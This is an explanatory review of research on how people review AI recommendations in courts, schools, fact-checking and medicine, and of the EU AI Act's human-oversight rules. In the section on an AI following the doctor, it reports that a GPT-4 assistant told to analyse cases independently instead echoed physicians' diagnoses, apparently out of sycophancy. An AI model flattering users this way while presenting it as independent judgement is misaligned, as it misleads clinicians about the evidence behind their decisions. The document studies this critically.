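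Some mistakes were hard to see. Workers caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. A reviewer may accept the second kind of mistake because they do not understand the rule, in which case more effort or scepticism would not help much.

### Being seen to follow the AI

People may also reject good advice because they worry about how following it will look. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) tested this with 220 Americans, who each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After giving an answer, they saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. They read in the instructions that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true. They earned a $5 bonus if they got one randomly chosen image right, so they had a financial reason to be accurate.

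All participants knew they would have a short video call with a researcher at the end to learn whether they had earned the bonus. Half also knew the researcher would tell them how often they had switched to the AI's answer and how this compared with the average participant. This feedback could not affect their pay, and the researcher was a stranger.

| | Call about the bonus only | Call also reviews use of the AI |
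|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs | 79% | 72% |
| Final answers that were right | 80.9% | 78.2% |
| Felt uncomfortable about the call | 27 of 110 | 42 of 110 |

Even the first group would have been more accurate if it had copied the AI every time. The second group rejected the AI's advice more often, and its accuracy was another 2.7 percentage points lower.

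The extra rejections seem to have been almost random. Participants' first answers were right 47% of the time, 38 points below the AI. When a participant and the AI gave the same answer, they were right or wrong together, so the whole gap came from the 55% of images on which they disagreed. On those images, the AI must have been about 69 points more accurate (38 ÷ 0.55). Across all 50 images, the second group switched to the AI's answer 4.5 points less often. If they had picked the extra advice to reject at random, their accuracy would have fallen by about 3.1 points (4.5 × 0.69), close to the actual drop of 2.7 points.

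Participants may have guessed that the researcher disapproved of relying on the AI, although the instructions were neutral. Almog regards such guesses as part of the effect, since employees also try to work out what their managers think. In an exploratory analysis, the whole drop came from non-white participants, but there were only about 84 of them, so this result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

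This is a warning for hospitals and agencies that monitor override rates, because reviewers who know about the monitoring may change how often they override. The change could also go in the opposite direction. Almog notes that an employee who rarely follows an AI may seem resistant to new technology, so in some workplaces people might accept bad advice to look modern.

Accountability to others can still help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Almog also describes a study by Grimon and Mills of child-protection workers who used an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. Managers encouraged the workers to consult the tool, and training explained what information they had about a case that the algorithm lacked. The workers did better with the tool, and Almog thinks this may be partly because using it carried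 less stigma. Institutions may therefore get better decisions if they hold reviewers accountable for the quality of their decisions rather than for how often they agree with the AI.

### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers each saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI, and then gave their own mark. The results differed from what we might expect of reviewers who distrust AI, that they would correct its mistakes more than a colleague's and perhaps over-correct by going past the right answer.

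The suggested mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student got four of the five answers right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student got only one right and deserved 2. Teachers had a list showing which answers were right, so they could easily work out the fair mark. The table shows how far their marks were from the fair mark on average.

| Fair mark | Suggested mark | Average error when a colleague suggested it | Average error when an AI suggested it |
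|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their average correction was 0.20 points smaller, or about 14%. Goulas and colleagues emphasise the difference after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, which is 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. The experiment therefore found no clear sign that teachers over-correct AI marks.

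The label had a small effect compared with the total error. The suggested mark was 5 out of 10 and the fair mark was 2, and the teachers' marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark after they had seen which answers were right. The teachers may have anchored on the suggested 5. However, no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, and some teachers may have been reluctant to give anyone a 2.

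It is unclear why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues argue that the AI label made the grader seem more competent, and calculate that this explains 73% of the effect. But they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to justify that mark.

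The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons, because the margins of error for some groups overlap. Still, the results give schools no reason to assume that the staff most comfortable with AI will be the best at checking it.

### Advice that matches a stereotype

A reviewer might accept an AI's recommendation about one person and reject a similar one about another. *Michael is better than Mehmet* describes experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who call this selective adherence. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor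 performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias. Their comparison shows that the algorithm had no special authority, but participants could still have given both sources more weight than the evidence warranted.

When the same researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants in the Netherlands, they did not find selective adherence. They suggested that the officials were more alert to discrimination after a national scandal in which the authorities had used an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate for childcare-benefit fraud. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. The evidence for selective adherence in this research comes from members of the public, although people often cite it as a finding about officials.

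*Michael is better than Mehmet* reports a hiring experiment in which 260 people could change an algorithm's scores for job applicants. For some participants, the scores were biased against applicants from one ethnic group. These participants changed more scores than the others, but when asked, about 60% of them said they had not noticed a bias. Some may therefore have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without seeing the pattern. An employer that relies on recruiters to report a biased算algorithm might not learn of the bias, even when they are overriding its scores.

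Participants with more negative attitudes towards the applicants' group were less likely to notice the bias. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between participants may explain the result. If the result holds, a biased system is more likely to go uncorrected when its reviewers have negative attitudes towards the group they are assessing.

### What judges do with a risk score

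Judges provide some of the best evidence on overrides outside the laboratory, because courts record both the judges' decisions and what defendants do afterwards. In the Dane County trial by Imai and colleagues, the judge chose between release on a signed promise (a signature bond) and cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to produce risk scores and recommend one or the other. The trial is especially useful because the judge saw the scores in only some cases.

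Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from this trial. They could calculate the recommendation even for cases where the judge never saw it.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
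| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when the score was visible and in 30.1% when it was hidden, so showing the score reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points. Most of the 232 departures that an override log would count when the score was visible were probably disagreements that would have occurred anyway, though a critic might see them as evidence of algorithm aversion.

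The score barely changed how often the judge required cash bail (25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it). It mainly changed which people had to pay.

To find out whether those changes were improvements, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses a court date or commits a crime. The other is requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The second kind cannot be observed, because nobody knows how a person required to post cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond.

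Randomisation still lets us compare the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom the same unknown number, N, would behave well on a signature bond. With the score hidden, 600 people receive a signature bond and behave well, so the other N − 600 have to pay cash bail unnecessarily. With the score shown, 610 people receive a signature bond and behave well, so the figure is N − 610. N cancels out when we subtract one figure from the other, so showing the score spares ten people from unnecessary cash bail.

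In the real data, showing the judge the score made no significant difference to either kind of error. For missed court dates and violent crime, following the score automatically would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made with or without it, mostly because it would have required cash bail from people who did not need it. Overall, the judge's departures from the score improved decisions. The researchers also tested a language model as a replacement for the judge, and it did worse, but this was in 2024 and current models are much stronger.

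The analysis leaves out one way the score could have influenced judges, because the researchers did not count other conditions a judge could order, such as monitoring or drug tests. A judge who rejected a recommendation of cash bail might still have added monitoring because the score was high.

### Which departures help, and whom

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions by 62 judges and, according to Almog, found that 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other six or so made better decisions than the algorithm recommended.

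*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes how the two groups of judges differed. Both had information that the algorithm lacked. The more successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this does little to predict whether someone will commit a crime or miss a court date. With so few successful judges, the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that overrides help when a reviewer has extra information and knows which parts of it matter.

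The quality of the score matters too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of how well six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment, separated people who went on to offend or miss court from those who did not. Studies of these tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a score is this imprecise, a judge who departs from it can make decisions much better or much worse, depending on the judge's skill.

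In Virginia, which gave judges risk scores for sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more lenient than the score suggested towards young, married and employed defendants, and harsher towards black defendants. The leniency towards young people may have been deliberate, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence even though young people reoffend more often. No such tradition justifies the harsher treatment of black defendants, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group.

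Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending. Whether the judges improved outcomes by departing from the recommendations therefore depends partly on how one weighs imprisonment against crime. They also assumed that people the judges imprisoned would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If the judges recognised that some of them were more dangerous, following the recommendations would have led to more crime than estimated.

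The risk scores had less effect on Virginia's judges over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this should ease fears that such scores cause automation bias in court, and they find no sign in the available studies that judges rely on scores too much. The decline is good evidence that judges don't inevitably become more deferential with practice. However, a judge who pays less attention to a score may be ignoring good advice as well as bad, and these studies rarely measure effects beyond the main decision.

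The economist Alex Albright has studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges also received recommendations based on risk scores. In one paper, she found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. The benefit of a lenient recommendation therefore depended partly on the defendant's race, though the finding does not show whether the overrides prevented any crimes.

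In later work, Albright argues that a recommendation can change a judge's incentives as well as their beliefs. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, but can put part of the blame on the algorithm if it recommended release. Albright found that lenient recommendations did make judges more lenient. Almog's participants rejected good advice because someone would see them following it, whereas these judges may have followed advice because it protected them. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice doesn't have that protection, and may risk more blame than if there had been no algorithm.

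## AI as a second opinion: order, independence and what agreement is worth

The Dane County judge's bail decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation more often when the judge could see the risk score than when it was hidden. The extra agreement came from the judge following the score, so a court learns less from it than from agreement between two opinions formed independently.

Patients ask for second opinions because two doctors who study a case separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. If the second doctor reads the first one's diagnosis and goes along with it, the patient learns very little from their agreement. The same is true of any AI system that gives a second opinion.

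### What agreement is worth

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they are right 64 ÷ 68 = 94% of the time.

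Now suppose the doctor sees the AI's answer and adopts it in half of their disagreements, but can't tell when the AI is right. The two disagree in 32% of cases, and each is right in half of those. The doctor therefore corrects a mistake in 8% of all cases and makes a new one in another 8%.

| | Separate opinions | Doctor adopts the AI's answer in half of the disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
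| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| They disagree | 32% | 16% |
| Right when they agree | 94% | 86% |
| Doctor's accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The doctor is exactly as accurate as before, so a study that only measured accuracy would find no harm. But suppose the hospital acts on a diagnosis when the doctor and the AI agree, and asks a senior colleague when they don't. If the doctor and the AI form their opinions separately, the hospital would act on 400 wrong diagnoses in 10,000 cases. Once the doctor starts deferring to the AI, that number rises to 1,200, and the senior colleague sees half as many cases.

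Two opinions can also share errors when neither has influenced the other. A doctor and an AI might both mistake a rare disease for a common one that looks similar. If mistakes like this raised the proportion of cases where both are wrong from 4% to 12%, the doctor and the AI would agree in 84% of cases and be right in 86% of those. The figures are the same for the doctor who gives way half the time, so nobody could tell from the final answers whether the doctor had followed the AI or both had made the same mistakes independently.

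Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, separated these explanations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in a random selection. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of the consultations where the suggestions were visible and 38.8% of those where they were hidden. The first figure alone would therefore overstate automation bias, because doctors often made the same error without seeing the AI's suggestion. The difference of 17 points could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

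The 38.8% is striking because there are many possible wrong diagnoses, so two independent opinions would rarely match. The researchers chose difficult cases, which probably misled the doctors and the AI in similar ways. The AI also worked only from the conversation, so if a doctor forgot to ask about a symptom, the AI had no information about it. An AI assistant that works from a consultation therefore depends on the doctor's questions, even if the doctor never looks at its suggestions.

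High agreement in everyday use is hard to interpret for the same reasons. The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of 102,059 online consultations. Because the clinicians had seen the list, this figure measures agreement and not accuracy, as the review notes.

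### Keeping the two opinions separate

One way to preserve the value of agreement is to never show the AI's answer to the person judging the case. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

With the figures from the example, the person and the AI are both right in 64% of cases. They disagree in another 32%, and the tie-breaker settles four out of five of those correctly, which adds 25.6 points. The procedure is right in 89.6% of cases, compared with 80% for the doctor who gives way half the time.

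In practice, errors are not independent, so the gains are smaller. The researchers reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. They simulated the procedure by pairing people who had worked without AI, and compared the results with those of people who received AI advice. The separate opinions did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

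The next table shows how disagreements ended.

| Who was right at first | Share of all cases | Settled correctly by a person who saw the AI's advice | Settled correctly by a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The person | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. This protected them from wrong advice, but the corrections they missed outnumbered the errors they avoided because the AI was right more often than they were.

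Tie-breakers were right only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, which is evidence that people and the AI tend to make the same errors. The first person had found the right answer, so these cases were presumably not especially hard for people. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, tie-breakers should have done at least as well on these cases as on those the first person got wrong.

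Independence may not explain the whole gain, because the procedure uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, whereas the people who received advice worked alone. They might have done better with a colleague to consult. The reanalysis also doesn't show that writing down your own answer before looking at the AI's is enough, since the people who received advice had already done that in at least two of the datasets (deepfakes and rearrests). *Judge first, then ask*, an online training module, nevertheless presents the reanalysis as a reason to answer first.

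A tie-breaker may be worth the extra cost where an organisation has a few very good people and many average ones. When the tie-breaker was among the most accurate third, the least accurate third of first readers did 17 points better than with AI advice, but when the tie-breaker was among the least accurate third, everyone did slightly worse than with advice. A hospital could therefore reserve its senior doctors for cases where a junior doctor and the AI disagree.

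A cheaper option would be to use more AI opinions instead of a second person. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tested second opinions written by language models on 300 published cases. In each run, a single model played several medical specialists and then combined their views in a final report. These reports scored higher than the opinion of one simulated specialist. But specialists played by the same model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a person and an AI that reason differently.

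Bokov and colleagues also note that a second opinion can be useful without changing the diagnosis. It may reveal missing information or an overlooked risk. Earlier research found that in some settings second opinions changed treatment more often than diagnosis. Agreement on the diagnosis therefore measures only part of a second opinion's value.

### Answering before the AI

Most workplaces cannot afford a second person for every disagreement, so designers have tried to protect the single reviewer's judgement. One approach, cognitive forcing, makes reviewers think first, for example by having them record an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in 2021 and reported that it could reduce overreliance on AI.

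People can rely less on an AI without getting better at judging when to rely on it. Mastrianni and colleagues reviewed research on such designs and concluded that they can make people accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong, and that users find these systems less useful. The veterinary radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first showed the same pattern. *Judge first, then ask* describes an experiment by Agudo and colleagues with 150 people. Those who answered first were nearly twice as likely as the others to be right when the AI was wrong, but did worse when it was right.

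People may hold on to whichever answer came first. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two experiments on time pressure. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, people answered first, and those with more time were more willing to give up their answer for the AI's. If this explanation is right, having the human answer first replaces one anchor with another, which helps only if the human's answer is the better anchor.

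*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. For each of up to six written cases, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google, then gave the AI their answers and could revise them. The graders did not know which group each answer came from.

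| Workflow | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's summary gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.) Both orders produced better results than ordinary resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap and could easily have missed a three-point gap.

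The AI-first group did score significantly higher, by about 9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The groups also differed in more than order, because physicians who answered first saw a table comparing their view with the AI's immediately after its analysis, while the table was optional for the others.

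When people saw the AI's advice after giving their own answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of these changes may have come from taking a second look rather than from the AI.

### When the AI follows the doctor

The trial also found that a second opinion can lose its independence for reasons unrelated to the doctor's weaknesses. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answer. The researchers became suspicious when they read the transcripts and decided to test whether the AI had followed this instruction, according to a preprint of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025).

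The researchers compared 29 cases in which the AI had seen the physician's answers with 29 in which it had not, matched so that both sets covered the same patients. They checked how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the physician's answers. When it had not, its list contained all three diagnoses from a physician working on the same patient in only 3% of cases. For the next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

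The samples are small, but a gap between 48% and 3% is far too large to be chance. The AI may have included the physician's ideas only to comment on them, since its list of five diagnoses had room for them. Everett and colleagues think a more likely cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can arise when developers train models on human ratings that reward agreement.

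The calculation is the same if the AI defers to the doctor. If the doctor in the earlier example never changed an answer, but the AI adopted the doctor's answer in half of their disagreements, they would still agree in 84% of cases and be right in only 86% of those. The doctor would probably not know that the AI had changed its answers. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 97% of the physicians who answered first said that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses, though in many cases the AI was partly repeating what they had told it.

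Giving an AI doctors' opinions does not necessarily make it less accurate. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a trade-press report on research by Lam and colleagues, says that the combined suggestions of several clinicians helped AI models rank diagnoses better. A hospital can get both an independent opinion and the benefit of clinicians' input by running the AI on the case alone, saving its answer, and only then giving it the doctor's view. Telling the AI to ignore the doctor's view is not a reliable substitute, at least with the model in this trial.

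### An AI that stops working

Answering first should help most when the AI is failing, because the reviewer has an unaided answer to compare with the wrong advice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers said that the AI was 96% accurate, but they had edited its recommendations so that they were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten.

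Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers predicted that the second group would be better at rejecting wrong advice.

In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time, less often than the AI they were checking. By the last block, in which the AI was always wrong, their accuracy had fallen to 58%. It was 52% among those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and 65% among those who saw the recommendation first. Because there were only two possible answers, the participants who answered first must have ended up agreeing with the AI 48% of the time.

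This is weak evidence that answering first does harm. The gap of 12.5 points is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. However, the test of whether the two groups changed differently across the four blocks was significant. Over the whole experiment, the groups were about equally accurate. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken, so the effect of this mismatch can't be separated from the effect of the wrong advice.

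There is stronger evidence that answering first is not enough. Participants who answered first were about as accurate in their unaided answers at the end as at the beginning, but they gave up right answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had read that the AI was 96% accurate blamed themselves for the disagreements.

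That explanation would also account for the surprising order effect, though the experiment did not test this. People who commit to an answer before seeing the advice notice each time the supposedly excellent system contradicts them, and the disagreements add up. Those who see the advice first may never form a separate answer, so they have fewer disagreements to count.

Few participants noticed that the AI was getting worse. Three people in each group mentioned this without prompting, and only 37.5% of all participants reported it when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. The AI declined unusually fast, within 40 recordings. A slower decline might be harder to notice. However, doctors in a hospital would also see the patient and might eventually learn the true diagnosis, which these participants never did.

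Answering before seeing the AI's advice usually makes people hold on to their own answer, which helps when the AI is less accurate than they are. But it gives them no new way to tell whether the AI is right, and if they have good reason to think the AI is better than they are, they may still abandon a correct answer. This may explain why studies of answering first have found different results. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) proposes an experiment that would help test this explanation by varying both the order and what people read about the AI's accuracy.

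### Reports that leave the decision open

Another way to protect the reviewer's judgement is to have the AI collect and organise information without recommending anything. In the word-puzzle and trauma experiments described earlier, this was not clearly better or worse than giving a recommendation. It may also help reviewers learn, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure and that would improve their later second opinions. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment on nutrition in which people who saw only the AI's explanations learned more than people without AI, while people who answered first and then saw a recommendation learned no more than people without AI.

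Patients may also prefer doctors to form a view before consulting the AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that people reading about imaginary consultations trusted the doctor more when the AI described information than when it suggested a diagnosis. Some said, without being asked, that they would want the doctor's view to come first.

The largest trial of an AI that prepares information for doctors took place in two hospitals in western China. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot asked about symptoms and medical history for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report for the specialist. The report also included a preliminary diagnosis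 and suggested tests, so it gave the specialist advice as well as information.

Tao and colleagues tested whether the 111 specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions by checking whether a statistical classifier could distinguish the specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from those on other patients. The classifier did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in any of the five parts of the notes they examined, including the diagnosis, the tests ordered and the treatment plan. They call this compelling evidence that specialists were not directly adopting the AI's content.

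This is good evidence against wholesale copying, since text pasted from a chatbot would probably have had a recognisable style, but it is much weaker evidence against influence. Suppose the chatbot suggests asthma for one patient and heart failure for another, and the specialist follows it both times. The notes would contain ordinary diagnoses in ordinary language, and the whole set of notes would look normal. To detect this kind of influence, the researchers would have needed a chatbot report on every patient, including some reports that the specialist never saw, as in the Spanish consultations.

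Among patients who had used the chatbot, its diagnosis matched the specialist's note in 66.7% of cases, and most of the other cases had no note to compare. We cannot say how much of that agreement the chatbot's report caused without knowing how often the two would have matched if the specialist had not read it.

The doctors' behaviour is mixed evidence on whether the chatbot changed their decisions. They spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, which is enough time to read a diagnosis but leaves little to absorb an argument. Consultations were 29% shorter when the patient had used the chatbot. Of the 72 specialists who called it useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. They may have used the suggestions only to confirm what they already thought, but given how highly they valued them, it would be surprising if the suggestions never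 changed a decision.

### When the AI is the better diagnostician

Independence can reduce accuracy if the AI is more accurate than the person it advises. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. General physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

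We can calculate how much accuracy a doctor would lose in this situation by being more independent. Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the doctor's, and b the share of cases that both get right. The AI alone is right in a − b of cases, and the doctor alone is right in h − b. If a design makes the doctor less willing to adopt the AI's answer, by the same amount whether the AI is right or wrong, the doctor will get fewer of the first group right and more of the second. The overall loss is proportional to (a − b) − (h − b), which is a − h. Because b cancels out, it makes no difference whether the errors are independent.

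| AI's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy | Effect of adopting the AI's answer 10 points less often in disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 2 points more accurate |
| 80% | 80% | No change |
| 90% | 80% | 1 point less accurate |
| 83% | 36% | 4.7 points less accurate |

Cognitive forcing would therefore be a bad idea for the difficult cases in the Microsoft study if it only made doctors more stubborn. Even the tie-breaking procedure would work poorly. In the hotel-review data from *Beyond AI advice*, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. If their errors were independent, the procedure's formula would give an accuracy of about 69%, lower than the AI's accuracy alone, because a person who is barely better than a coin flip settles every disagreement.

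A doctor's separate opinion would also be weaker evidence of whether the AI was right. Suppose a doctor who is right 36% of the time and an AI that is right 83% of the time make independent errors and never choose the same wrong diagnosis. When they disagree, the AI is right about 76% of the time, the doctor is right about 9% of the time, and otherwise both are wrong. Disagreement is therefore a reason to order another test, but rarely to prefer the doctor's answer.

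The comparison with physicians included no specialists or teams, although they normally handle cases this difficult, as Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. The study was also a simulation, and EconoTimes points out in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that it did not establish whether patients would do better. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre reports that in a trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, AI made no significant difference to short-term patient outcomes. Still, the emergency cases were more typical and the gap there was 33 points, so the AI's advantage does not seem limited to rare diseases.

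In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that combinations of people and AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than the human alone when the human was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. We would expect this if people can recognise bad advice in their own area of strength but interfere with good advice outside it.

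Later reviews in medicine report similar results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using a language model did not always do better than the model alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, in which clinician–AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This finding is in some tension with a rule that clinicians should always answer before seeing the AI's output.

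In Everett and colleagues' trial, a milder example, physicians with AI scored 82% or 85% and the AI alone scored 87%, a difference that was not significant. The physicians apparently no longer lowered the AI's performance much, but there was no sign that they improved it. The medical reference service epocrates summarises an article arguing that AI alone may soon do better than physicians, or teams that physicians control, at five basic cognitive tasks in medicine. It also notes that two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

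An institution can keep the human and AI opinions independent and still give the AI's more weight when it combines them, just as the best weight for a numerical estimate depends on how accurate each source is. The loss of accuracy comes from letting the less accurate party decide every disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* mentions systems that learn from past cases when to rely on the human and when to rely on the AI, but these systems need records of how each performed without seeing the other's answers.

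Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard Medical School, proposes a simpler division of labour, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its output only when they are uncertain. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study by his group in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one standard measure, but giving them its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure.

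This would avoid most of the disagreements that people handle badly. But nobody would form an opinion on the cases where the AI is confident, and a failing AI may remain confident. To notice the kind of decline that Schlicker and colleagues simulated, a hospital would need clinicians to read some of those cases without seeing the AI's answer.

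## What the law asks of human review, and how to test whether review is independent

Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to recommend which applicants should receive a hardship payment. A caseworker makes each decision and can reject any recommendation. A court examining a decision could ask whether the caseworker had the power to override the AI, whether they knew its advice might sway them, or whether they would have decided the same way without it. The agency's rules would show that the caseworker had the power, and its training records might show that they knew of the risk, but neither would show what they would have decided without the AI.

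### Awareness under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in education, credit scoring, public services and criminal proceedings. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware that they may follow the output automatically or trust it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

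These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards on how providers can comply were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as those above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

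Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the law explicitly gives the provider the duty to enable awareness of the bias, although the deployer controls causes such as workload, available time and training. The paper argues that deployers should share this duty wherever they control the causes.

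Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet Article 14's awareness requirement with just a paragraph in the user manual. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so in their view the provider's measures should make automation bias less likely. No court has had to decide whether they are right. The text requires awareness and the power to override, but doesn't mention independence.

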